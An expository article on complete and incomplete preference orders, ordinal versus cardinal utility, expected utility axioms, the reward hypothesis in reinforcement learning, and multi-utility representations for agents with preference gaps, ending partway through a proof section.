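# Partial and total preference orders in decision-making agents, and optimisation from comparisons alone

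## Orders, scales and the difference between them

In decision theory, a preference order is an agent's ranking of the outcomes it may bring about. The agent may be a person, a committee or a computer program. Economics, most of decision theory and most of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward) assume that this ranking is complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or ranks them equally. They also assume that the ranking has a numerical scale, so that it makes sense to ask how much better one outcome is than another. Writers often make both assumptions at once by giving the agent a utility function, but an agent can satisfy either assumption without the other.

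Economists have long argued over whether preferences can be measured on a numerical scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they once largely agreed that people seek pleasure and that the quantity of pleasure drives their decisions. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should therefore keep to comparisons of better and worse. In 1934, John Hicks and Roy Allen wanted to remove numerical magnitudes from economics altogether. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, instead derived magnitudes from preferences among gambles. The dispute now also bears on engineering, because developers fine-tune language models on judgements of which answer is better. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr,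 Panangaden and Precup, 2023) points out that the guarantees theorists had proved for such methods assumed a hidden numerical reward behind the judgements.

### One relation and what follows from it

Weak preference, written A ≽ B, means that A is at least as good as B for the agent. Every other preference relation between A and B can be defined by whether A ≽ B and whether B ≽ A.

| Is A ≽ B? | Is B ≽ A? | How the pair stands |
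|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for A, written A ≻ B |
| no | yes | strict preference for B, written B ≻ A |
| yes | yes | indifference, or a tie, written A ∼ B |
| no | no | incomparability, or a preferential gap |

Completeness is the assumption that no pair ever falls in the bottom row.

Nearly everyone also requires weak preference to be reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C). A relation with both properties is a preorder, which may contain both ties and gaps. A partial order is a preorder without ties between distinct items. A total preorder may have ties but has no gaps, and a total order has neither. In the diagrams, an item is strictly better than any item connected below it by a line.

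```
  Preorder         Partial order     Total preorder      Total order

      w                  w                  w                 w
     / \                / \                 |                 |
  x~y   z              x   y               x~y                x
                        \ /                 |                 |
                         z                  z                 y


|


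z
```

In the preorder, x and y tie, and z is incomparable with both. The diamond next to it can be read as a robot-planning example from *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024), in which a gardener, Bob, owns a robot bee with a small battery. His tulips are short-lived, so he most wants the bee to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower (w). He least wants it to pollinate only daisies, only orchids or nothing (z). Pollinating two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids (x), and pollinating only tulips (y) fall between these. Bob ranks neither x nor y above the other, and he does not consider them equal.

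Names vary by field. A total preorder is also called a weak ordering, and a total order is also called a chain or a linear order. Many authors use "partial order" for any ranking with gaps. This causes little confusion, because grouping tied items into classes turns every preorder into a partial order on the classes. "Indifference" is more likely to mislead. Akopian and Gorokhovik (2011), in *On extension of partial orders to total preorders with prescribed symmetric part*, use it for every pair in which neither item is strictly better, so the term covers both ties and gaps.

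### Telling a tie from a gap

If an agent prefers neither A nor B, the two may or may not tie. The standard test is to sweeten one option, for example by replacing A with a slightly better version, A+.

If an agent with transitive preferences is indifferent between A and B and strictly prefers A+ to A, it must also strictly prefer A+ to B. Since A+ ≽ A and A ≽ B, transitivity gives A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the strict preference for A+ over A. So if the agent has no preference between A and B, and still has none between A+ and B, it has a gap between A and B rather than indifference. The proof doesn't apply to a gap because it requires A ≽ B, which is false when there is a gap.

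In the best-known example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person chooses between a successful career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They do not seem equally good either, because a slightly better legal career would then have to beat the musical one, and it does not seem to. Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it for preferences to Leonard Savage (1954) and to Duncan Luce (1958), who credited Howard Raiffa.

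In 1957 the logician Sören Halldén distinguished two senses of "equally good", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025). Two items are equally good in the negative sense if neither is better than the other, and in the positive sense if exactly the same things are better than each and exactly the same things are worse. The two careers are equal only in the negative sense, because the improved legal career is better than the original one but not better than the clarinet career.

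The test works in only one direction, because an agent that prefers A+ to B may have been indifferent between A and B, or may have had a gap that the improvement was large enough to close. The test also assumes transitivity, which fails for agents that cannot notice small differences. For example, an agent might have a numerical scale but form a preference only when two values differ by more than 1. If A is worth 0, B 0.8 and A+ 1.5, the agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. This pattern was supposed to reveal a gap, but here it results from the agent's inability to notice small differences.

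Philosophers also disagree about what a gap in a preference order is. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), an applied paper on the French university admissions platform, treats a tie as information and incomparability as a lack of information.

An applicant may lack a preference between two courses only because she has not yet compared them, but not every gap in a preference order is of this kind. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother, would be just as torn if he fully knew the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences allows for gaps that reflection would resolve by revealing an existing ranking, gaps that could be resolved in several ways, and gaps that may never be resolved, such as the choice between the destruction of the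 pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A committee whose members disagree may also have no settled ranking, as *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) observes. The paper therefore treats completeness as a mark of decisiveness and transitivity as the mark of rationality.

### What the numbers mean

A utility function u gives each item a number so that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set has one, such as the function that gives each item the number of items it is at least as good as. For the total preorder in the diagram, this yields 4 for w, 3 for x and y, and 1 for z. Infinite sets can require further conditions. An incomplete ranking has no such function, because any two numbers can be compared. A single function can at most give A the larger number whenever A ≻ B, but it then also ranks items between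 which the agent has no preference. A multi-utility representation avoids this by using a set of functions, with A ≽ B exactly when every function gives A at least as large a number as B.

The meaning of utility numbers depends on which relabellings preserve it. Ordinal utilities can be relabelled in any way that keeps their order, so if three outcomes have utilities 1, 2 and 3, then 1, 4 and 9 serve equally well. Cardinal utilities allow only a change of zero and unit, which *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) writes as V = αU + β with α greater than zero. Multiplying by 20 and subtracting 10 turns 1, 2 and 3 into 10, 30 and 50, and the two steps remain equal. Squaring the original utilities instead gives steps of 3 and 5. Temperature is cardinal in the same way. The step from 27°C to 29°C equals the step from 41°C to 43°C, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit. Order alone is enough for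 some comparisons of size, such as that the distance from best to worst is at least the distance from best to middle, but it doesn't determine whether the step from best to middle is larger than the step from middle to worst.

An order ranks outcomes without giving the distances between them, and those distances matter when outcomes depend on chance. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose an agent can have the middle of three outcomes for certain or a lottery with an even chance of the best or the worst, and judges each option by its average utility. If the utilities are 1, 2 and 3, both options average 2. If they are 1, 4 and 9, the lottery is better, averaging 5 against 4. If they are 1, 2.5 and 3, the lottery is worse, averaging 2 against 2.5. All three sets of utilities represent the same order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theorem starts with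 preferences among lotteries and derives a cardinal scale from them.

### Dropping one assumption at a time

| | Ordinal | Cardinal |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | A shopper ranks every bundle of fruit, with ties, and the utilities record only the order | A self-driving car's planner gives every possible path one weighted cost |
| **Incomplete** | Bob ranks four results of pollination and leaves two of them unranked | Analysts measure liver-allocation rules in deaths, distance and regional access, with no rate of exchange |

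The examples come from Wang, except for Bob's garden. The car shows that completeness and a scale can each exist without the other. Its planner uses weights set by engineers to combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one number. Keeping only the resulting ranking of paths removes the scale but preserves completeness. Keeping the separate measurements without the weights preserves each measurement's scale, but the planner can no longer rank a safer, less comfortable path against a riskier, smoother one.

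The liver case is of the latter kind. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for deciding how far a donated liver should travel, and recorded deaths, transport distance and differences in access between regions. One rule dominates another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Rules that no other rule dominates are called non-dominated, or Pareto-optimal, and the analysts left the choice among them to policymakers. A list of non-dominated rules does not show that anyone's preferences are incomplete. Wang points out that three apples and four oranges, and one apple and seven oranges, may both be non-dominated whether the shopper is indifferent between the bundles or finds them incomparable.

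The two assumptions are easy to confuse because philosophers use the word "incommensurable" in two ways. Some apply it to options when one is better but nobody can say by how much, as oatmeal may be better than cereal for breakfast. Others use it only for options that have no ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values notes that the field has no separate term for order without a scale.

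### Agents that act over time

Many agents make a series of choices in a world they only partly control. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. A reward is a number attached to what happens at each step, and the standard goal in reinforcement learning is to maximise the expected sum of rewards. That goal ranks all policies completely and on a cardinal scale.

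Because the environment involves chance, each policy is a lottery over whole courses of events. Wind, a passing bird or a flat battery may keep Bob's bee from the result he wants most. Suppose one policy gives a 60 per cent chance of x and otherwise z, and another gives a 60 per cent chance of y and otherwise z. Bob's diamond does not rank x and y against each other, and it gives no reason to rank these two policies either.

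### Filling the gaps

Every partial order extends to a total order that keeps all its strict preferences. Edward Szpilrajn proved this in 1930, and he also showed that for any incomparable pair one can choose an extension that ranks the pair in whichever direction one likes. Akopian and Gorokhovik state both results. The sweetening example is small enough to work through. The agent prefers A+ to A and has ranked B against neither, so there are three total orders to choose from:

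- A+ ≻ A ≻ B
- A+ ≻ B ≻ A
- B ≻ A+ ≻ A

Allowing ties adds two more, with B level with A+ or level with A. In all five, the agent either prefers A+ to B or prefers B to A. The original agent had neither preference, so every way of completing its ranking adds at least one. The original order can still be recovered from its total extensions taken together. Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller proved in 1941 that a partial order consists of exactly the rankings shared by all its total extensions, and here the three orders without ties share only the ranking of A+ above A.

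Szpilrajn's theorem gives no reason to pick one extension over another, so anyone who needs a complete ranking needs a rule for choosing one. In an example from *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures*, an applicant ranks a and c equal, with b below both, and also ranks d below c and e below d. These preferences don't rank b against d or e. An optimistic rule puts b level with d, and a pessimistic rule puts it level with e. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* instead looks for the complete ranking closest to the incomplete one. A complete ranking is always available, so the dispute is over whether a rational agent must have one and whether it must come with a scale.

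One position holds that a rational agent needs both an order and a scale. Its standard form is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the orthodox normative theory. A rival position holds that rational preferences may have gaps. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, lists this as one of two standard readings of the choice between law and the clarinet. A third position holds that an order without a scale is enough. Colaço Carr and colleagues support it by proving that optimal policies can exist even when no reward function expresses the agent's goal.

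## The case for one complete ranking on a numerical scale

Under expected utility theory, every outcome has a number, and an agent should choose the option with the highest average. Defenders of the theory derive these numbers from four conditions on preferences among lotteries. They argue that a rational agent meets all four, and prove that any agent that meets them ranks lotteries by the average of some utility function.

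### The four axioms

Here A, B and C are lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one possible result. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions are usually stated as follows:

- **Completeness:** for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- **Independence:** for any C and any p above 0, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
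- **Continuity:** if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p for which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the independence axiom with a coin-toss example. An agent must choose between two lotteries that both give C on heads. On tails, the first gives A and the second gives B. Suppose somebody has already tossed the coin and hidden the result. If it landed heads, the choice makes no difference, and if it landed tails, an agent that prefers A does better with the first lottery. So the agent should rank the lotteries the same way it ranks A and B.

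Continuity rules out absolute priorities. For example, a hospital violates continuity if it refuses any increase in the risk of death, no matter how much money it would save, because no probability of the saving would exactly balance the remaining probability of a death.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) supports transitivity by arguing briefly that no coherent goal can involve a cycle of preferences. It says less in favour of completeness, which it describes as requiring a judgement about every pair of options, even if that judgement is indifference. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends completeness, transitivity and independence by arguing that agents who violate them can end up paying for what they could have kept for free.

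The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes:

u(p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, so it is a cardinal scale. The agent need not have any numbers in mind, since the theorem only requires its preferences to fit them.

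### How comparisons yield numbers

The proof works by calibration, much as a thermometer maker marks the freezing and boiling points and then places other temperatures between them. Suppose Bob's neighbour Alice has a complete ranking of his four pollination results, w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z.

1. Take the best and worst outcomes, w and z, and give them utilities 1 and 0. Independence implies that Alice prefers a gamble between w and z when it gives w a higher probability.
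2. For each outcome in between, find the gamble between w and z that Alice considers exactly as good. Continuity guarantees that there is one. Say that x ties with an 80 per cent chance of w, and y with a 50 per cent chance. Their utilities are then 0.8 and 0.5.
3. In any other lottery, replace each outcome with the gamble that ties with it. By independence, Alice is indifferent to the replacement.
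4. The lottery has now become a single gamble between w and z. Its probability of w equals the average utility of the original outcomes, so Alice prefers whichever lottery has the higher average.

Suppose one policy for the robot bee gives a 60 per cent chance of x and otherwise z, while another gives a 90 per cent chance of y and otherwise z. To Alice, the first is as good as a 48 per cent chance of w (0.6 × 0.8) and the second is as good as a 45 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.5), so she prefers the first. If y were as good to her as a 60 per cent chance of w, the second policy would be as good as a 54 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.6), and she would prefer it. She ranks the four results in the same order in both cases, so that order alone does not determine which policy she prefers.

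Completeness enters the proof twice. The first step needs a best and a worst outcome, and an incomplete ranking may have neither. The second step needs a point at which Alice's preference changes over. As the chance of w rises from 0 to 100 per cent, there is a range in which y is at least as good as the gamble and a range in which the gamble is at least as good as y. If Alice can compare y with every gamble, the two ranges together cover all the probabilities, and where they meet she is indifferent. (The continuity axiom as stated above builds this tie in. Weaker versions say only that small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference, and they need completeness to produce the tie.)

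Bob may have no single point at which he switches from preferring y to preferring a gamble between w and z. He might prefer y when the chance of w is below 40 per cent, prefer the gamble when it is above 70 per cent, and have no preference in between. Then y has no single utility for him. Suppose he is offered either a 90 per cent chance of y or a 48 per cent chance of w, with z otherwise in both cases. He can value the first only at somewhere between a 36 and a 63 per cent chance of w. Because 48 per cent falls within that range, he has no preference between the two.

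### Why reinforcement learning uses one number

In reinforcement learning, the return is the sum of the rewards over a course of events. Many systems discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The value of a policy in a given state is the average return it earns from there.

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, at least one policy has the highest value in every state, so "the best policy" has a definite meaning. That policy need not remember the past. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive this from an axiom they call memorylessness, which requires an agent to rank the possible futures from a state in the same way however it got there. They assume that every policy has a well-defined value.

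Scoring outcomes with a single number also makes the best policy much easier to find. With ten states and four actions in each, there are more than a million policies that always take the same action in the same state. The Bellman recursion finds the best one without comparing them one by one.

First, it splits the return into the next reward and everything after it. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the states it may lead to. Second, it takes the best action and assigns that action's value to the current state:

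V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over possible next states. Suppose the bee can visit a tulip bed for a reward of 5 and then be in a state worth 4, or visit a daisy bed for a reward of 2 and then be in a state worth 10 or 6 with equal probability. With γ at 0.9, the tulips are worth 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6, and the daisies 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2. The bee should go to the daisies, and its current state is worth 9.2. The value of an earlier state can be calculated from that number without a record of the later choices. A program can start with a guess for every state and repeat the calculation until the values settle.

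The first step adds and averages values, which requires a scale, and the second picks a maximum, which requires a complete ranking. If neither of two actions were at least as good as the other, the second step would have no single value to carry back to earlier states.

Learning from experience uses the same arithmetic. Suppose the program estimates the current state's value at 7, then receives a reward of 2 and reaches a state it values at 8. Based on this new evidence, the earlier state is worth 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2, which is 2.2 more than the estimate, so the program raises the estimate by some fraction of 2.2. This one number gives both the direction and the size of the correction. A designer who cares about several things must therefore decide how to trade them off before training starts.

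*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) adds that expected utility theory has the practical advantage of separating the specification of rewards from the mechanics of the environment. Alice's utilities stay the same whether the wind blows the bee off course one time in ten or one time in two, so a designer can fix the goal before knowing how the environment works.

### When a reward can express a goal

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis states that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal that the agent receives. This is a much stronger claim than that rewards are convenient, because it implies that designers can use rewards without ruling out any goal.

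The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just one desired way of behaving. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a designer who wants a particular policy can give a reward of +1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. This works only if the designer already knows what the agent should do. In a more demanding version, a goal is a ranking of all lotteries over courses of events, including mediocre ones, and the rewards must reproduce that ranking.

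Bowling and colleagues answered that question for preferences over lotteries on finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The four axioms already guarantee a utility for every history, so one could define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on the whole history, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To obtain one, Bowling and colleagues needed a fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference.

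Temporal γ-indifference concerns the size of preferences, but it can be stated entirely in comparisons. If an agent satisfies the first four axioms, it prefers A to B by as much as it prefers C to D exactly when it is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, because the two lotteries then have the same average utility. Other odds can express that one difference is a multiple of another. The axiom requires that putting the same step t in front of both A and B multiply the difference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. When the factor is 1, an agent facing two equally likely histories does not care which one t delays.

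Their theorem states that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ give every history a utility of the form

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t · h is the history h with t placed in front of it. This is the first step of the Bellman recursion, now derived from preferences. The discount comes from the preferences too, so on this account it is part of the goal and not a setting that an engineer may adjust freely.

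Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a closely related result by adding memorylessness to the four axioms. This gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier, possibly greater than 1, on everything that follows. To get a plain sum of rewards, they needed a stronger axiom, additivity. Additivity implies that if an agent prefers one first half of a journey to another, and one second half to another, it must prefer the journey that combines the two preferred halves. That may be reasonable for a delivery round, but it's less so for a holiday on which the traveller wants variety.

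Some goals fail these tests. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. In one of their examples, an agent passes through two states with the same two actions, and the designer will accept any policy that takes a different action in each. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes both actions optimal in each state, so the policies that repeat an action are optimal too. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom. The usual remedy is to add the earlier action to the state, so that the reward can depend on whether the agent repeats it.

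Extra memory doesn't help when the goal violates the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal can violate them when a designer maximises one quantity subject to a limit on another. For example, a taxi company might want as many trips as possible while keeping its average energy use at or below 50 units a day.

| Plan | Average trips | Average energy use | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
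| A | 20 | 40 | yes |
| B | 30 | 60 | no |
| C | 10 | 20 | yes |
| Even chance of A or C | 15 | 30 | yes |
| Even chance of B or C | 20 | 40 | yes |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When it mixes each with C, both mixtures are within the limit and the one containing B delivers more trips, so the preference reverses, which independence forbids. A defender of the axioms can reply that the company should weigh energy use against trips instead of imposing a limit, but that would change its goal, and the hypothesis was supposed to cover the goals people have.

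So the reward hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the axioms, the first of which is completeness. The theorems give no reason to think a goal is defective because it violates completeness, so that claim needs a separate argument.

### The argument from behaviour

The most common argument for completeness is that an agent always does something. If someone offers it A or B, it takes one of them, and even refusing to answer is an action with consequences. An observer can record A ≽ B whenever the agent takes A, and after enough offers will have a complete ranking. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, call completeness "almost a truism" when economists infer preferences from a consumer's choices. They add that the axiom still has some content, since it requires the same choice under the same conditions. But no single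 choice between two options could refute it, whereas a single observation can typically refute one of the other axioms.

The argument seems especially strong for machines. A taxi's control program must send some command to the wheels at every moment, and a theory that concludes only that neither command is better gives it no way to choose. Gilboa and colleagues make a similar point about advisers. An expert may give a policymaker a careful but incomplete ranking, and the policymaker's eventual choices between the options it leaves unranked may not even be transitive.

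The reply is that an agent can pick an option without preferring it. The economist Michael Mandler distinguishes psychological preference, an agent's judgement that one option is better, from revealed preference, the ranking an observer infers from choices. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, observes that it is natural to regard psychological preference, but not revealed preference, as incomplete. According to Mandler's *Economics without Preferences*, people who cannot reach a judgement still choose, often by keeping what they have or taking the safest option. They need not regard what they chose as better. If someone tosses a coin to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist, the result does not show which she preferred.

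Mandler also argues that economists lost their original reason for expecting complete judgements. While they believed that every good produced some quantity of pleasure, they could explain why a person can compare any two goods. When they gave up measuring pleasure, they kept the completeness axiom without a new psychological explanation for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hicks and Allen still understood preferences as mental evaluations rather than mere records of choice, so the argument from behaviour does not show that preferences in their sense are complete.

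Preferences inferred from choices can also fail to be transitive. Suppose an agent judges A+ better than A but doesn't rank B against either. It may pick A over B on Monday, B over A+ on Tuesday and A+ over A on Wednesday, without contradicting its judgements. Yet the observer records A ≽ B, B ≽ A+ and a strict preference for A+ over A, which together violate transitivity. The recorded choices are complete but intransitive, even though the agent's judgements are transitive and only lack completeness. The title of Mandler's 2001 chapter, *A difficult choice in preference theory: rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both*, states this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs one relation with both properties, so a defender of complete rankings can't take completeness from behaviour and transitivity from judgement.

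A defender can answer that an agent should fill gaps in its preferences by a consistent rule. Gilboa and colleagues propose such an account, with two preference relations. A preference is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. They expect only the subjective relation to be complete. They compare the objective relation to a criminal trial, in which guilt may remain unproven, and the subjective one to a civil case, in which the court must find for one side.

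In their model, a decision maker has a utility function but cannot settle on one probability for an uncertain event. Say she puts the chance of severe flooding somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent. A sea wall is worth 10 if the flood comes and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility lies between 3 and 7. Spending the money on schools is worth 4 either way. She has no objectively rational preference, because the wall is better under some of her probabilities and worse under others. The subjective relation ranks options by their worst cases, so she chooses the schools, since 4 is more than 3.

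This rule ranks every pair and its ranking is transitive, but it doesn't maximise expected utility. If a third project is worth 10 without a flood and 0 with one, its expected utility also lies between 3 and 7, so she prefers the schools to it too. But if she tosses a fair coin between the wall and the third project, she has an even chance of 10 whether or not the flood comes. The toss is worth 5 at every probability she considers, so she prefers it to the schools. Under expected utility, a coin toss between two projects that are each worse than the schools could not be better than the schools. Her rule therefore violates independence, which shows that a ranking can be complete without fitting von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale.

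## The case that preferences may have gaps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory, thought it conceivable, and perhaps more realistic, that a person might be unable to say either which of two options she prefers or that they are equally desirable (quoted at the start of Karni and Vierø's *Comparative Incompleteness*, 2020). The completeness axiom rules out such gaps. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) built a theory that allows them and called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. He thought that completeness, like other axioms, misdescribes real life, but that it is also hard to accept as a standard for rational people.

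Gaps can come from missing information, as when a town council cannot rank a sea wall against new schools because it doesn't know how likely a flood is. Sometimes the missing information is about the agent. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) includes cases in which an analyst knows only some of a person's preferences, so the gaps are in the analyst's record and may not be in the preferences themselves.

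Gaps can also remain when an agent knows the facts, because the options differ in values that have no common measure. Karni and Vierø describe a patient who must choose between treatments offering 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life and 15 more years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 and 13.5 quality-adjusted years, but the patient may not accept trading length of life for quality at that rate. But the lack of a common measure does not by itself prove that the patient has no ranking.

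A committee that ranks one plan above another only when every member does can have gaps even if none of its members has any.

### The small-improvement argument

The argument that the choice between law and the clarinet involves a gap has four premises:

1. The law career is not better than the musical one.
2. The musical career is not better than the law career.
3. The law career with slightly higher pay is not better than the musical one either.
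4. If the two original careers were equally good, the better-paid law career would be better than the musical one.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that neither of the original careers is better, and premises 3 and 4 imply that they are not equally good. Premise 4 follows from transitivity, so most critics attack the other three. They can admit that the person is reluctant to rank the careers and still hold that a ranking exists.

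One explanation is ignorance. Some philosophers hold that vague words such as "better" have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, one career may be better than the other even though the person cannot tell which. Suppose she knows only that law's advantage over music is between −10 and 10 on some scale of value. A pay rise in law worth 1 shifts the range to −9 to 11, and she still can't tell which career is better.

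Ignorance explains her judgements more easily than it explains her lack of a preference. If she considered every value in the range equally likely, law's average advantage would be 0 before the pay rise and 1 after it, so an agent that goes by averages would choose law after the rise. A defender of this view could add that she still has no preference because she has no definite probabilities for the values in the range. But then her preferences would have gaps even if the values of the two careers can be compared.

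Another explanation is that the ranking is indeterminate. There may be several acceptable ways to make "better" precise, some putting law first and others music. It is then neither true nor false that law is better, so the first three premises are not true. Gustafsson describes the person as not wanting to judge that either career is at least as good as the other, which is weaker than judging that neither is. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument cannot establish strict incomparability, because it does not distinguish strict incomparability from this kind of vagueness.

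The philosopher John Broome gave a reason to prefer indeterminacy to incomparability. Imagine a series of law careers that improves in tiny steps from dismal to superb. A career in music is better than the worst of them and worse than the best. If some careers in the middle are incomparable with music, the boundary between these and the careers that are better than music is presumably vague. Near that boundary, it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better than music. Broome holds that when a claim is false and its reverse is not, the reverse is true. Law would then be definitely better than music near the boundary, which contradicts the assumption that the boundary is vague. He concludes that if there is vagueness, there is no incomparability.

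His argument depends on that principle, and critics have offered counterexamples to it. A defender of gaps can reply that a claim may be closer to the truth than its rival without being true. The dispute matters for the money-pump argument for transitivity, which Gustafsson argues fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate.

Ruth Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but holds that the careers can still be compared. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equally good. Chang also offers a chaining argument about artists in different fields. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter. If the painter improves in small steps, each affecting only the quality of his painting, he can eventually become as creative as Michelangelo. Chang argues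 that no such step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared even if neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

The chain resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, and critics have blamed vagueness here too. Chang considers their objections misguided. Even if she is right, the preference order still has a gap, because when two careers are on a par, neither is at least as good as the other. The order can be complete only if the ranking is unknown or indeterminate. The small-improvement argument makes gaps plausible, but it does not rule out either explanation.

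### From one utility function to a set

Aumann dropped completeness and looked for a single utility function that respects whatever preferences the agent has. This function gives p a higher expected value than q whenever p ≻ q, and the same value whenever p ∼ q. Its main merit, as Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, is that if an agent picks the option with the highest expected value, it does not prefer any other available option. Whether such a function exists depends on the details of the continuity axiom. In a correction, Aumann (1964) stated that one of his theorems was false without either a stronger continuity condition or the assumption that finitely many linear functions define the preference order.

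Nobody can work out from a single function which pairs the agent leaves unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solved this problem with a multi-utility representation for lotteries. They require the possible prizes to form a compact metric space. Any finite list of outcomes qualifies, and so does every sum of money from £0 to £100. Weak preference must be reflexive and transitive and satisfy independence. It must also satisfy a form of continuity that doesn't presuppose ties: if pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences of lotteries approach p and q, then p ≽ q. Under these conditions there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

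p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

where E_p[u] is the average utility of lottery p according to u.

Bob's ranking of pollination results, which does not rank x against y, is a small example. Let U contain two functions, u₁ and u₂. Both give the best result, w, a utility of 1 and the worst, z, a utility of 0. The first gives x 0.8 and y 0.4, and the second gives x 0.5 and y 0.7.

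| Lottery | Average of u₁ | Average of u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| P: 60 per cent chance of x, otherwise z | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Q: 60 per cent chance of y, otherwise z | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| R: 20 per cent chance of w, otherwise z | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Bob prefers both P and Q to R, because both functions rank them above R. The functions rank P and Q differently, so he has a preference gap between them. Raising the chance of x in P to 62 per cent changes its averages to 0.496 and 0.31. As in the small-improvement argument, both functions rank the improved lottery above P, but they still differ on whether it ranks above Q.

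Comparing options two at a time can miss something when Bob is able to randomise. Let S be a 33 per cent chance of w and otherwise z, which averages 0.33 on both functions. Bob has no preference between S and P or between S and Q. But if he tosses a fair coin to choose between P and Q, he gets an average of 0.36 on both functions, so he prefers the coin toss to S. Evren's theory permits this pattern of preferences, and he also proposes a stricter standard of choice that would rule out choosing S. (Opaque sweetening is a related puzzle, in which a hidden coin toss decides which of two incomparable prizes comes with a small bonus.)

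### Why unanimity follows from the axioms

With finitely many outcomes, the proof is mostly geometry. We can write each lottery as a list of probabilities and subtract one list from another. For example, P − Q is +0.6 for x, −0.6 for y and 0 for the rest. We call p − q a favourable difference if p ≽ q.

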